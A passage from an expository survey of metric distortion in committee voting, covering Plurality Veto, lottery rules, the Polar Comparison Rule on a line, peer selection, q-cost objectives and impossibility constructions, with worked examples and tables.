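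The copying argument relies on the fact that a committee's total divided by k equals the expected total of a winner drawn with equal chances from its members. Babashah and colleagues use this to treat a committee rule as a lottery that gives k candidates the same chance.

Normally, though, a committee is compared with the best k different candidates, and a lottery with the single best one. Take the 99 voters at 0 and one voter at 1, and suppose only a and b stand for two seats. Then {a, b} is the only possible committee, so its ratio is 1. Drawing a winner from it at random gives an expected total distance of 50, whereas electing a gives 1.

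The difference disappears if one candidate may hold several seats. The best committee then gives all k seats to the best candidate, and a deterministic committee rule is equivalent to a lottery whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k. In February 2026, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* that, for some constant ε > 0, such a lottery can guarantee an expected ratio of at most 3 − ε on every profile. The lottery draws with equal chances from a list of candidates, possibly with repeats, whose length has a fixed limit regardless of the number of voters and candidates.

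Their proof starts from maximal lotteries, against which no challenger wins more than half the votes on average. A maximal lottery has distortion at most 3, but the number of candidates it might select may grow with the size of the field. Cai and colleagues draw a fixed number of candidates from it and show that, with positive probability, choosing from this sample with equal chances has distortion only slightly above 3. They prove a similar approximation for the stable lotteries described in the first section. When the distances bring a maximal lottery's distortion close to 3, stable lotteries do better, so a fixed mixture of the two stays below 3. To find the list without randomness, one can test all short lists in order of length and stop at the first whose worst-case ratio is low enough. This takes polynomial time because the length is bounded.

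From a list of length L, we can fill any committee with k ≥ L seats. Copy the list as many times as it fits, and give the remaining seats, say r of them, to the Plurality Veto winner. The ratio is then at most

(1 − r/k)(3 − ε) + (r/k) × 3 = 3 − ε(1 − r/k),

which is below 3 because r is smaller than L. Hence a deterministic rule beats 3 for every large enough k, as Cai and colleagues point out. The gain they prove is only some constant ε, so an organiser shouldn't expect much from the theorem itself. Nor do repeated seats help every small committee. With two seats, the three-voter cycle still forces a ratio of 2.5.

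Whether repeated seats make sense depends on the institution. Cai and colleagues mention the two Roman consuls, who held equal power by taking turns each month. A candidate with two places on a longer roster would take two turns. A council could also give one person several votes, but the result doesn't apply to a panel that needs k different people.

### Candidates on a line

If all the voters and candidates lie on a line, we can infer much more about the distances from the ballots. Babashah and colleagues first remove every candidate whom all the voters rank below some other candidate. The rankings then determine the order of the remaining candidates along the line, but not which end is the left. Pairwise majorities also give the median voter's ranking, since at least half the voters agree with her about any two candidates.

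On either side of the median voter, candidates closer to her have lower totals. The best committee can therefore be a block of neighbouring candidates around her, and the main choice is how many to take from each side. Seating her top k can get this split wrong, because she may slightly prefer every candidate on one side to every candidate on the other. Babashah and colleagues note that her ranking alone can't guarantee a ratio below 3.

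Their Polar Comparison Rule uses the size of the majorities to correct for this. With two seats, let x and y be the first and second choices of the median voter, and let z be the nearest candidate to x on the side away from y. The rule gives the first seat to x. It gives the second to z if more than 41.4% of the voters (exactly 1/(1 + √2)) prefer z to y and fewer than 41.4% prefer y to x, and otherwise to y. At least half the voters prefer y to z, so the rule is biased towards balancing the two sides, as z can win the seat with minority support.

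The five ballots from the Plurality Veto example fit a line with the candidates in the order a, b, c, d. Voter 3 is the median, so x is b, y is a and z is c. Two of the five voters (40%) prefer c to a. This is just under the threshold, so the rule elects {a, b}, the same committee as before.

The threshold balances two kinds of error. If z misses out because at most 41.4% of voters prefer z to y, then at least 58.6% prefer y to z, and y's total distance is at most 2/0.586 − 1, or about 2.41, times z's. For the cases in which z wins, Babashah and colleagues show that if the ratio were above 2.41, it would stay above 2.41 as the voters were moved towards a suitable point. The voters end up at only two or three locations, where a direct calculation rules out such a ratio. The rule's distortion is therefore at most 1 + √2.

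No two-seat rule on a line can do better than 2.414. Suppose there are two candidates at −1 and two at 1, and 41 of 100 voters prefer the pair at −1. If a rule seats the pair at 1, the 41 voters could be at −1 and the other 59 at 0. Each elected candidate then has a total distance of 141 and each loser a total of 59, for a ratio of 2.39. If the rule seats one candidate from each end, the 41 could be at 0 and the 59 at 1. The elected candidates' totals then average 100, while the candidates at 1 each have a total of 41, for a ratio of 2.44. Seating the pair at −1 is worse, with a ratio of 3.88 for the same voter positions. As the smaller group approaches 41.4% of voters, the first two ratios both approach 2.414.

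With three seats, the rule seats both x and y. The last seat goes to either u, the next candidate outward from x, or v, the next candidate outward from y. The rule chooses u if at least 40% of the voters prefer u to v, and v otherwise. This achieves 7/3, which is again the best possible.

For larger committees, Babashah and colleagues extend the reduction so that each round can fill two or three seats. They use as many three-seat rounds as possible and fill any remaining seats with one or two two-seat rounds. If the rule with the higher distortion goes first, the combined distortion is the average of the rules' distortions, weighted by seats. This order works because the first rule's choices are compared with the lowest-cost members of the best committee, who account for at most a proportional share of its total cost. The upper bound is 7/3 when k is a multiple of 3, 7/3 + 0.32/k when dividing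 k by 3 leaves remainder 1, and 7/3 + 0.16/k when it leaves remainder 2.

| Seats | No rule on a line can beat | Polar Comparison Rule guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.22 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 2.37 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.33 |
| 7 | 2.14 | 2.38 |

The lower bounds in the table assume that at most half the candidates win. For larger committees, Babashah and colleagues prove a lower bound of 1 + (m−k)/(3k−m), which is 1.2 for nine seats and twelve candidates. In any metric, not just on a line, Repeated Plurality Veto guarantees 1.67 for that committee, and its bound is below 7/3 whenever more than 60% of the candidates win seats.

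Fotakis and colleagues mention a much smaller bound for the sum of the voters' costs on a line, (2k−1)/(2k−3), which tends to 1 as the committee grows. It can't apply to the sum cost when only rankings are known, because the evenly divided election above forces a ratio of at least 2 for every k.

Keeping the worst-off voter's sum cost low is easy when voters and candidates lie on a line. Babashah and colleagues prove that, once dominated candidates are removed, any committee that excludes the leftmost and rightmost remaining candidates is within a factor of 2 of the best. All its members stand between the two outermost voters, so those two voters' costs add up to k times the distance between them. No committee can make that sum smaller, so at least one of the two voters always has a cost of at least half of it.

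The rule and its guarantee both require the voters and candidates to lie on a line. If the ballots contain a majority cycle, an organiser has to use a rule for general metrics.

### When the voters elect some of themselves

A department choosing a committee from its own staff has even more information, because every voter's position is also a candidate's. With one seat, this lowers Plurality Veto's factor from 3 to 2 in any metric. Each voter is her own favourite, at distance zero, so the term d(j,t) drops out of the proof.

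Cembrano and Shahkarami study such elections on a line, where the ballots reveal the order of all n people. For the total sum cost, one or two seats present no difficulty. The median person is the best single winner, and the best pair consists of the two medians if n is even, or the median and her nearest neighbour if n is odd. For larger committees they elect the k people in the middle, which has distortion at most

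(2/k) × (n − √(n(n−k)))

when n − k is even. If n − k is odd, n − k − 1 replaces n − k under the root. With 100 people, the bound is 1.03 for ten seats, 1.17 for fifty and 1.52 for ninety.

The proof moves people who share a location left or right, always in a direction that doesn't lower the ratio, until everyone is at one of two points. We can check the fifty-seat figure directly with 35 people at one point and 65 at another, one unit away. The middle fifty include 10 of the 35 and 40 of the 65, so the total cost is 35 × 40 + 65 × 10 = 2,050. Choosing all fifty from the larger group costs 35 × 50 = 1,750, so the ratio is 1.17. In the version of the paper published in May 2026, Cembrano and Shahkarami add a proof that, for each k ≥ 3, no rule can guarantee a ratio below 1.0914.

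Their results for the other objectives are less uniform.

| Objective | Rule | Guarantee | No rule can beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sum cost, k ≥ 3 | The middle k | Between 1 and about 2 | 1.09 |
| Total q-cost, q ≤ k/2 | None | No constant | – |
| Total q-cost, q ≥ k/2 + 1, k ≥ 3 | A general rule | 3 | Between 1.5 and 2 |
| Total q-cost, q = k = 2, n even | The two medians | 2 | 2 |
| Total q-cost, q = k = 2, n odd | Favorite Couple | 4/3 | 4/3 |
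| Worst-off voter's sum cost, k ≥ 3 | Half from each end | Just under 1.5 | 1.5 − 1/k |
| Worst-off voter's q-cost, q ≤ k/3 | None | No finite bound | – |
| Worst-off voter's q-cost, q > k/3 | Half from each end | 2 | 2 |

For the total q-cost with q ≥ k/2 + 1, the exact lower bound is 2 − (k−q)/(4q−k−3), which rises to 2 when q = k. The gap between this bound and 3 remains open except for two seats. With two seats, a good pair must be close to the median and to each other. If two people rank each other above everyone else, that is some evidence that they are close. Favorite Couple first looks for such a pair that includes the median person. If there is none, it takes the people two places to her left and right and elects the one she prefers. The second seat goes to the person between her and the one she prefers.

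Minimizing the cost to the worst-off voter requires the opposite kind of committee. Under the sum cost, the highest cost always falls on one of the two people at the ends of the line, and their costs add up to the same amount for every committee. The best committee therefore splits that amount between them as evenly as possible. Taking half the members from each end is optimal for two seats, and has distortion 1.5 − 1/(2(k−1)) for larger even k and 1.5 − 1/(k(k−1)) for odd k.

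This rule relies on the end candidates being voters themselves. Babashah and colleagues give an example with two seats, voters at 0 and 1, and candidates at −1, 0 and 1. Electing the candidates at −1 and 1 gives each voter a cost of 2, while electing those at 0 and 1 gives each a cost of 1. In peer selection, electing the end candidates matters less for the worst-off voter's q-cost. Once q exceeds k/2, any committee is within a factor of 2 of the best, and no rule can guarantee a smaller factor.

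## When most of the committee counts: treating whole committees as candidates

In a parliament that decides by majority vote, a voter has reason to want more than half the members close to her. Caragiannis and colleagues give this as a case for a q-cost with q above k/2. In a council of nine, the q-cost with q = 5 is the distance within which a voter finds a simple majority of the members, and a higher q gives the distance for a supermajority. When q is above k/2, a voter's costs for whole committees behave like distances to single candidates, so a rule can treat each committee as a candidate.

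### Any two voters share a member

Suppose k = 3 and q = 2, so a voter's cost depends on the two members nearest to her. Two voters may have different nearest pairs, but any two pairs chosen from three members have at least one member in common. In general, any two sets of q members from a committee of k share at least 2q − k members, which is positive when q > k/2.

The shared member links the two voters' costs. Write cᵢ(X) for voter i's q-cost for committee X. If q > k/2, then for any voters i, j and any committees X, Y,

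cᵢ(X) ≤ cᵢ(Y) + cⱼ(Y) + cⱼ(X).

This is the four-point inequality with committees in place of candidates. To prove it, let y be a member of Y who is among the q nearest for both voters. Then d(i,y) ≤ cᵢ(Y) and d(j,y) ≤ cⱼ(Y). Now take the q members of X nearest to j. At most q − 1 of them can be among i's q − 1 nearest members of X, so at least one of them, x, is i's q-th nearest or farther away. Hence cᵢ(X) ≤ d(i,x), while d(j,x) ≤ cⱼ(X). Putting these together,

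cᵢ(X) ≤ d(i,x) ≤ d(i,y) + d(j,y) + d(j,x) ≤ cᵢ(Y) + cⱼ(Y) + cⱼ(X).

For example, suppose voter i is at 0 on a line and voter j is at 10. Committee Y has members at 1, 4 and 9, and committee X has members at 2, 12 and 13. With q = 2, voter i's costs are 4 for Y and 12 for X, and voter j's are 6 for Y and 3 for X. The member of Y at 4 is among the two nearest for both voters, and the inequality is 12 ≤ 4 + 6 + 3.

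The proof needs q > k/2 only to find y. With a smaller q, each voter can have her own members of Y. In the earlier 60/40 example with q = 1, {A1, B} has cost 0 for every voter, while {A1, A2} has cost 0 for the sixty and 9 for each of the forty, so the inequality would require 9 ≤ 0.

### Electing a committee with a single-winner rule

The first section showed that any table of distances that satisfies the four-point inequality can be completed to a metric. Here the table contains the q-costs, with a row for each voter and a column for each committee, so the q-costs are distances in a metric whose "candidates" are committees. The ballots also determine each voter's ranking of these committees by her q-th favourite member of each, and the rule may break ties either way.

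A single-winner rule can therefore take the rankings of committees as input, and its guarantee, such as a distortion of 3, applies to the total q-cost.

No deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Suppose A and B are two sets of q candidates that together contain more than k people. All voters rank the candidates who are in both sets first. Half the voters then rank the rest of A, the rest of B and everybody else, in that order, while the other half put the rest of B ahead of the rest of A. A committee of k can't include all of A and all of B, so suppose it leaves out someone from A. The candidates in A could all be at one point, along with the first half of the voters. All other candidates could be 2 units away, with the second half of the voters midway between. The first half have fewer than q committee members at their location, so each of them has a cost of 2, and each voter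 in the second half has a cost of 1. With a committee that includes all of A, these costs would be 0 and 1, so the ratio is 3. If the committee leaves out someone from B, the same layout works with the roles reversed.

Caragiannis and colleagues use two disjoint sets, which requires at least 2q candidates, and leave open the case with fewer. Letting the sets overlap gives the same bound whenever there are more candidates than seats.

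This method is difficult to use because every voter has to rank all possible committees, and with 30 candidates and 10 seats there are 30,045,015 of them. However, a voter's top k candidates are easy to read off her ballot, and no committee has a lower q-cost for her in any consistent metric.

### Seating one voter's top k

The simplest fast procedure picks a voter at random and elects her top k candidates. This is the committee version of random dictatorship, which elects a random voter's favourite. The procedure's expected total cost is at most 3 − 2/n times the optimum.

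Let Tⱼ be voter j's top-k committee and O the best committee. Since cⱼ(Tⱼ) ≤ cⱼ(O), the inequality for committees gives

cᵢ(Tⱼ) ≤ cᵢ(O) + cⱼ(O) + cⱼ(Tⱼ) ≤ cᵢ(O) + 2cⱼ(O).

Adding this up over all pairs of different voters gives at most 3(n−1) times the total cost of O. The n remaining terms, in which a voter judges her own top k, add at most the total cost of O. Each voter is equally likely to be drawn, so dividing by n gives an expected total cost of at most 3 − 2/n times that of O.

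The procedure uses a single ballot and ignores the order of the names in its top k. But its guarantee holds only on average over draws. Suppose 99 voters and k candidates are at 0, and one voter and another k candidates are at 1. The expected total is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 99 = 1.98, against an optimum of 1, but the total is 99 if the draw picks the lone voter.

No lottery is needed to bound the worst-off voter's cost. Both costs on the right-hand side of the last inequality are at most the highest individual cost under O, so seating any voter's top k keeps the maximum cost within a factor of 3 of the best possible.

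### From 9 to 3

An organiser who wants a deterministic rule for the total cost can use the top-k committees as a shortlist. There are at most n of them, however many candidates stand. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that this shortlist always includes a committee within a factor of 3 of the best. Let j be the voter with the lowest cost for O. Then cⱼ(O) ≤ cᵢ(O) for every voter i, and the inequality above becomes

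cᵢ(Tⱼ) ≤ 3cᵢ(O).

Summing over the voters shows that the total for Tⱼ is at most three times the total for O. We can't tell from the ballots which voter j is, but her committee is on the list. If we apply a single-winner rule with distortion 3 to the list, the total for the elected committee is at most three times the total for Tⱼ, and so at most 3 × 3 = 9 times the total for O.

A deterministic rule could guarantee a factor of 3 by considering every committee, but the fast version guaranteed only 9. Caragiannis and colleagues called the best factor for a fast deterministic rule the main question their work left open. The journal version of their paper still describes it that way, but by then Kizilkaya and Kempe (2022) had shown in *PLURALITYVETO* that the best factor is 3 and that the same shortlist is enough.

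Suppose Plurality Veto runs with all 30 million committees as candidates. Each committee starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. At most n committees have any points, and if ties for first place go to the voter's own top k, these are exactly the top-k committees. Voters can veto only committees that still have points, so the others play no part and can't win. Running Plurality Veto on the shortlist is therefore the same as running it on all the committees, and the guarantee of 3 against every committee still applies.

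The two factors of 3 in the earlier argument don't multiply, because the winner's guarantee is relative to O itself, not to the best committee on the shortlist. This also holds for the rule that Gkatzelis and colleagues used to settle the single-winner question, which Caragiannis and colleagues applied to the shortlist. The fast rule of Caragiannis and colleagues therefore already had distortion 3, although their proof only established a bound of 9.

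This example has five voters, five candidates, three seats and q = 2. Voters 1 and 2 have the same top three, so the shortlist has four of the ten possible committees. {a, b, c} starts with two points and the other three with one each. Each entry shows a voter's second favourite member of a committee and that member's place on her ballot.

| Voter's ballot | {a, b, c} | {a, d, e} | {b, c, d} | {c, d, e} | Vetoes |
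|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a b c d e | b, 2nd | d, 4th | c, 3rd | d, 4th | {c, d, e} |
| 2: a b c e d | b, 2nd | e, 4th | c, 3rd | e, 4th | {a, d, e} |
| 3: c d b a e | b, 3rd | a, 4th | d, 2nd | d, 2nd | {a, b, c} |
| 4: d e c b a | b, 4th | e, 2nd | c, 3rd | e, 2nd | {a, b, c} |
| 5: e d a c b | c, 4th | d, 2nd | c, 4th | d, 2nd | {b, c, d} |

Voter 1 is indifferent between {a, d, e} and {c, d, e}, and whichever she vetoes, voter 2 vetoes the other. Voter 3 would veto {a, d, e}, but it has no points left by her turn. The winner is {b, c, d}, although {a, b, c} began with more points. Ties like voter 1's are common because many committees share a q-th favourite, so an organiser needs a tie-breaking order as well as an order for the vetoes.

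Voters don't have to submit full rankings. Kizilkaya and Kempe point out that under Plurality Veto, each voter gives only her first choice and, when her turn comes, her least favourite among the remaining candidates. For committees, each voter names k candidates and later strikes one committee from a list. However, voters may have to wait through up to n turns.

Another drawback is that the result depends on the order in which voters cast their vetoes. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (Peters, 2023) shows how to avoid this. All voters can reduce the score of their least favourite remaining candidate at the same time and at the same speed, moving on when its score reaches zero. The last candidate left has the same guarantee of 3. Peters also notes that every distortion-3 rule known in 2023 began by weighting candidates according to their first places. A rule that achieved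 3 in some other way might need to consider all possible committees, and its guarantee could be as weak as 9 if it considered only the shortlist.

Caragiannis and colleagues also asked whether filling the seats one at a time with a single-winner rule could achieve a factor below 9 for some large q, such as q = k. It can, because the earlier averaging argument for the farthest-member cost gives this procedure a factor of 5, although vetoing whole committees still has the better guarantee.

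### How good can a shortlist be?

Before Kizilkaya and Kempe's result, the natural way to improve on 9 was to find a better shortlist. If a shortlist always includes a committee within a factor ρ of the best, then any distortion-3 rule applied to it guarantees 3ρ. For the shortlist of voters' top-k committees, ρ is close to 3. For example, suppose each of n voters has her own group of k candidates at distance 1, another group of k is at distance 1 from everybody, and all other distances are 3. Each voter ranks her own group first and the common group second. The common group has a total cost of n, while any voter's own group has a cost of 1 for her and 3 for everyone else, for a total of 3n − 2. Every committee on the shortlist therefore has 3 − 2/n times the cost of the best one. No rule that elects only voters' top-k committees can guarantee better than 3 − 2/n, even with a lottery, so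 random dictatorship has the best guarantee of any such rule.

With very few voters, a perfect list (ρ = 1) is possible. Caragiannis and colleagues go through every way of naming one candidate per voter as her q-th favourite member, which gives mⁿ combinations. For each combination, they look for one committee that fits it. One is enough because all committees that fit have the same cost for every voter in every consistent metric. To find one, they sort the candidates into at most 3ⁿ types, according to whether each voter ranks them above, level with or below the candidate named for her. Whether a committee fits then depends only on how many members come from each type. The counts must add up to k, and each voter must rank exactly q members no lower than her named candidate. Checking this takes polynomial time if n is fixed.

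Calling this method polynomial overstates its speed, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of voters. With 30 candidates, three voters give 27,000 combinations, but five give 24.3 million, nearly as many as there are ten-member committees. This method is not needed for a factor of 3, because Plurality Veto already achieves that. The method may still be useful for a panel of three or four voters, because its list always contains the best committee, so any single-winner rule or lottery keeps its full guarantee.

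For larger electorates, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time procedure can guarantee any constant ρ below 1 + 2/e, or about 1.74, unless P = NP (which would mean that many problems widely believed to be intractable have fast algorithms). Their proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose K sets from a collection that together contain as many elements as possible. Feige showed in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some K sets cover every element from those in which no K sets cover more than about 63% of them (1 − 1/e).

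To turn coverage into an election, make each element a voter and each set a candidate, and add q − 1 candidates whom all voters rank first. A voter is at distance 1 from these popular candidates and from the sets that contain her, and at distance 3 from the other sets. The committee has q − 1 + K seats. It never hurts to seat all the popular candidates, so the real choice is which K sets to add. A voter's q-th nearest member is then at distance 1 if one of the chosen sets contains her and at distance 3 otherwise. If K sets cover everyone, the best total is n. If they cover only 63%, the total is

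0.63n × 1 + 0.37n × 3 ≈ 1.74n.

If a short list always included a committee below 1.74n in the first case, one could therefore solve Feige's problem by checking the coverage of each committee on the list. The argument still works if the procedure is given all the distances, so part of the difficulty comes from computation rather than missing information.

Multiplying by 3 gives 5.2, the lowest guarantee provable by this two-step method. Caragiannis and colleagues also give a slightly weaker limit, 4.5, that needs no assumption about P and NP. Their example has m voters and m candidates, both divided into pairs, and q = k = m/2. The two voters in a pair rank the same two candidates at the bottom but disagree about which is last. A coin toss for each pair decides which of the two voters is at distance 3 from her last choice. All other distances are 1.

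The best committee takes the harmless candidate from every pair and has a total cost of m. If a committee chosen without seeing the coins includes one candidate from a pair, the two voters' combined cost is 2 or 4 with equal chances. If it includes both, the cost is 4, and if it includes neither, the cost is 2. The committee averages one member per pair, so its expected total is 3m/2. For large m, the actual total is very unlikely to be much lower. The chance that it is below (3/2 − ε)m is at most e^(−ε²m). So any list of fewer than e^(ε²m) committees must fail for some outcome of the coins. With 1,000 candidates and ε = 0.1, for instance, no list of 22,000 committees can guarantee a factor of 1.4.

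Neither limit applies to Plurality Veto. It achieves a distortion of 3 with a shortlist whose best committee may be almost three times as far from the voters as the optimal committee.

### Which lotteries carry over

Since the reduction works for any single-winner rule, it also works for lotteries. Running Shah's lottery on all the committees gives an expected total q-cost of at most 2.1441 times the optimum, and the slightly lower bound from Cai and colleagues also carries over. Both bounds are well below random dictatorship's in a large electorate. But the example with the common group shows that any such lottery must sometimes elect a committee outside the shortlist, one that isn't any voter's top k.

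The rule in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* illustrates the problem. It uses a veto lottery or a maximal lottery with equal probability. The veto lottery starts with each candidate's share of first places as its score, lets all voters simultaneously lower the scores of their least favourites, and averages the scores over time. When the candidates are committees, the veto lottery involves only the shortlist. The maximal lottery depends on majority comparisons among all the committees, so calculating it directly for 30 candidates and 10 seats again means dealing with 30 million committees.

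Kizilkaya and Kempe offer a lottery that always picks from the shortlist. It runs Plurality Veto for a chosen number of vetoes, then draws the winner with probabilities proportional to the remaining points. With no vetoes this is random dictatorship, and with n − 1 vetoes it is Plurality Veto. The expected ratio is at most 3 however many vetoes are used, so an organiser can choose how much to leave to chance and keep that guarantee.

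The ballots with the two sets A and B show that no lottery can guarantee an expected ratio below 2. No committee can include all of both sets, so the lottery selects all of one of them with probability at most 1/2. In the layout that favours this set, the expected ratio is at least (1 + 3)/2. Caragiannis and colleagues list the higher single-winner bound of 2.1126 for every q above k/2. For q = k, we can prove it by replacing each candidate in a hard single-winner election with k identical copies. Every voter's cost for a committee is then at least their cost for k copies of any one of its members, so mixing different candidates never helps. For smaller q, mixing can help, so this argument doesn't establish the bound. With k = 3 and q = 2, suppose three voters' distances to x, y and z are (1, 1, 3), (3, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). Three copies of any one candidate have a total cost of 5, while {x,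 y, z} has a total cost of 3.

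## When only the nearest members count: what no rule can guarantee

When q is at most k/2, two voters can rely on entirely different members, so a rule can no longer treat committees as candidates. For a council of nine (k = 9), no rule has finite distortion when q is 3 or less. When q is 4, the best possible distortion is finite but grows in proportion to the number of voters. The constant factor of 3 is possible only when q is at least 5.

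### Three seats for four candidates

The smallest example has four voters, four candidates and three seats, and each voter cares only about her nearest member (q = 1). The table gives the ballots and two layouts on a line that agree with them. Each voter stands at the same point as her favourite candidate.

| Voter | Ballot | Position, layout A | Position, layout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X1 X2 Y1 Y2 | 0 | 0 |
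| 2 | X2 X1 Y1 Y2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Y1 Y2 X2 X1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Y2 Y1 X2 X1 | 3 | 3 |

A rule has to leave out one candidate. If it leaves out Y1 or Y2, the true layout may be A. The voter whose favourite was left out is then at distance 1 from the nearest member, so the total distance is 1. Leaving out X1 instead would have given a total of 0, because X2 stands at the same point. If the rule leaves out X1 or X2, the true layout may be B, where the total is again 1 and leaving out Y1 or Y2 would have given 0. Whichever candidate the rule leaves out, its total may be positive when the best committee's total is 0, so its distortion is infinite.

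A lottery doesn't help. It always leaves out one of the four, so for at least one of the two pairs, the probability that it leaves out a member is at least 1/2. In the layout that separates that pair, the expected total is at least 1/2, while the lowest possible total is zero.

Caragiannis and colleagues credit Piotr Skowron with suggesting an example for q = 1, which they extended to every q up to k/3. *Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election* (Pulyassary and Swamy, 2025) uses the same four rankings for an election in which the voters are also the candidates. So knowing that every candidate shares a position with a voter doesn't help either.

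### Larger committees

In the general case, the candidates are divided into blocks of q, with one more block than a committee can seat in full. Half the blocks are on the left of a line and half on the right, with one more on the right if the number of blocks is odd. Each block has one voter, who ranks its members first, then the other blocks on her side from nearest to farthest, then the blocks on the other side from nearest to farthest.

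Any committee lacks at least one member of some block. If that block is on the right, we can place all the left-hand blocks and their voters at a single point and space out the right-hand blocks, each with its own voter. The voter whose block is incomplete then has fewer than q members at her position, so her q-cost is positive. A committee with every member of the right-hand blocks and any q candidates from the shared left-hand point would give every voter a q-cost of zero. If the incomplete block is on the left, the same argument works with the sides reversed.

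The proof uses q ≤ k/3 to ensure that the better committee fits into k seats. Putting a side's blocks at one point saves seats only if that side has at least two blocks. Both sides therefore need at least two, for a total of at least four. The construction has one more block than a committee can seat, so the committee must have room for at least three.

With eight seats and q = 2, for example, there are ten candidates in five blocks, with two blocks on the left and three on the right. If a committee lacks one of the six candidates on the right, both left-hand blocks could be at 0 and the right-hand blocks at 4, 5 and 6. The best committee then has all six candidates from the right and two from the left. If the committee has all six, it has only two of the four candidates on the left. The left-hand blocks could then be at −4 and −3 with everyone else at 0, and the best committee would have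 four members from each side.

If a lottery has any chance of leaving out a right-hand candidate, its expected cost is positive in the first layout. If it has no such chance, it always leaves out a left-hand candidate, so its expected cost is positive in the second. The construction uses one voter per block, but each voter can be replaced with any number of copies, so the same problem arises in large electorates.

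Electing almost everyone doesn't help either. With nine seats and q = 1, the construction has ten candidates, so the rule only leaves one out. Chen, Li and Wang's factor of 3 for k = m − 1 therefore can't hold for the nearest-member cost with three or more seats, although Cembrano and Shahkarami, among others, describe it as a result for that cost.

### Small distances instead of zeros

These ratios may be infinite only because every distance that counts is exactly zero for the best committee, which never happens in a real election. To test this, we can place the four candidates from the first example on a line in the order X1, X2, Y1, Y2, each with the voter who ranks that candidate first. Let g be the gap between the two X's and h the gap between the two Y's. The ballots agree with this layout whenever the gap between X2 and Y1 is at least as wide as both g and h.

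Leaving out either X now makes the total distance g, because one voter has to go to the other X. Leaving out either Y makes it h. The rule's ratio is therefore h/g or g/h, and the ballots are the same for every choice of g and h. If the candidates are sites for clinics in four villages, the western villages could be 100 metres apart and the eastern ones 10 kilometres apart, or the other way round. If a council builds three clinics and makes the wrong pair of villages share one, the total distance is 100 times the minimum. The ratio has no upper limit even though no two villages are in the same place and, if the middle gap is wider than both of the others, no voter has to break a tie. A lottery chooses the wrong pair with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two cases, so its expected ratio has no upper limit either.

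*Low-Distortion Clustering with Ordinal and Limited Cardinal Information* (Burkhardt, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2024) also avoids zero distances, and it lets the rule elect more members than the committee it is compared with. The voters choose the committee from among themselves. Suppose eight people form two halves, each made up of two pairs. Everyone ranks herself first, then her partner, then the other pair in her half, then the other half. Choose one person r. The distance between any two people is D if the smallest group (a pair, a half or all eight) containing both also contains r, and 1 otherwise.

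Everyone is within distance 1 of a committee member if the four seats go to r, r's partner, one member of the other pair in their half, and one member of the other half. But r is at distance D from everybody else, so any committee without r leaves r with a cost of D, and D can be as large as we like. The rankings are the same whichever of the eight people r is, so a rule must seat all eight to guarantee a finite ratio to the best committee of four.

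For a committee of k, this construction has 2^(k−1) people, or 512 when k is ten. Burkhardt and colleagues show that 2^(k−1) seats are also enough to keep the maximum cost within a factor of 2 of the best committee of k, though few institutions could enlarge a committee that much. Their procedure starts with any one person. In each of k − 1 rounds, it assigns everyone to the nearest member so far, and each member then adds the person they rank lowest among those assigned to them. For the total cost, they prove that the number of seats must also grow with the logarithm of the number of voters.

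### What the rankings leave out

With a single winner, one voter's large stake sets a lower bound on the other voters' distances. This can fail when q = 1, because the best committee can give each group of voters its own member. A large loss for one group then puts no lower bound on other voters' distances from the best committee, and the optimum can be arbitrarily small.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, for any k and q, the top-q candidates of some set of at most k/q voters still form a good committee. Every voter's cost under that committee is at most three times her cost under the best committee, O. The researchers find these voters by going through the electorate in order of cost under O, from lowest to highest, and selecting each voter whose q nearest members of O include none of the q nearest members of any voter already selected. Since these sets of q members don't overlap and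 O has k members, at most k/q voters are selected.

Any other voter v shares one of her q nearest members, x, with a selected voter j whose cost under O is no higher than hers. Writing cᵥ(O) for v's q-cost, we have for every candidate z in j's top q

d(v,z) ≤ d(v,x) + d(j,x) + d(j,z) ≤ cᵥ(O) + 2cⱼ(O) ≤ 3cᵥ(O).

When q is above k/2, we select only one voter, and the result reduces to the earlier fact that some voter's top k has at most three times the optimal cost. For smaller q, a rule needs the right combination of voters, and the order in which we went through them depends on the hidden distances. In the four-voter election, there are four ways to choose three voters. Two of them give a committee with zero cost in layout A, and the other two give one with zero cost in layout B.

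It would be enough to know the distances between the candidates. Anshelevich and Zhu (2018), in *Ordinal Approximation for Social Choice, Matching, and Facility Location Problems*, study rules that have this information but know only rankings from the voters. For facilities this is realistic, since a city knows where its possible sites are even if it doesn't know where everyone lives. For the nearest-member cost, they pretend that each voter v stands at her favourite candidate tᵥ and choose the committee W that would then have the lowest total. Writing d(v,W) for the distance to the nearest member of W, we have

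SC(W) ≤ Σ d(v,tᵥ) + Σ d(tᵥ,W) ≤ Σ d(v,tᵥ) + Σ d(tᵥ,O) ≤ 2 Σ d(v,tᵥ) + SC(O) ≤ 3 SC(O).

The second step holds because W is the best committee for voters standing at the points tᵥ, and the last holds because no member of O is closer to v than her favourite. This again gives a factor of 3, and the rule needs only each voter's first choice. Finding W exactly can take a very long time, but with the fast approximation methods known in 2018, Anshelevich and Zhu guarantee factors of 6.35 for the total cost and 5 for the maximum cost.

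In the four-voter election, this method leaves out a member of whichever pair is closer together. The ballots show that each pair is closer together than the two pairs are to each other, but not which pair is closer together. An organiser who can't measure these distances has to choose a weaker benchmark, aim for proportional representation instead, or ask some voters for distances.

### Two seats and 101 voters

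When q is above k/3, the optimum can still be zero, but a rule can always find a committee that achieves zero if one exists. Doing so has a serious drawback. Suppose there are two seats, q = 1 and 101 voters. Fifty voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z, another fifty rank them Y, X, Z, and one ranks them Z, Y, X.

Suppose first that the rule leaves out Z. The hundred voters could all be at 0 with X and Y, while Z and the last voter are at 1. The last voter is then at distance 1 from the nearest member of {X, Y}, but with {X, Z} every voter would be at distance 0 from the nearest member, so the ratio is infinite.

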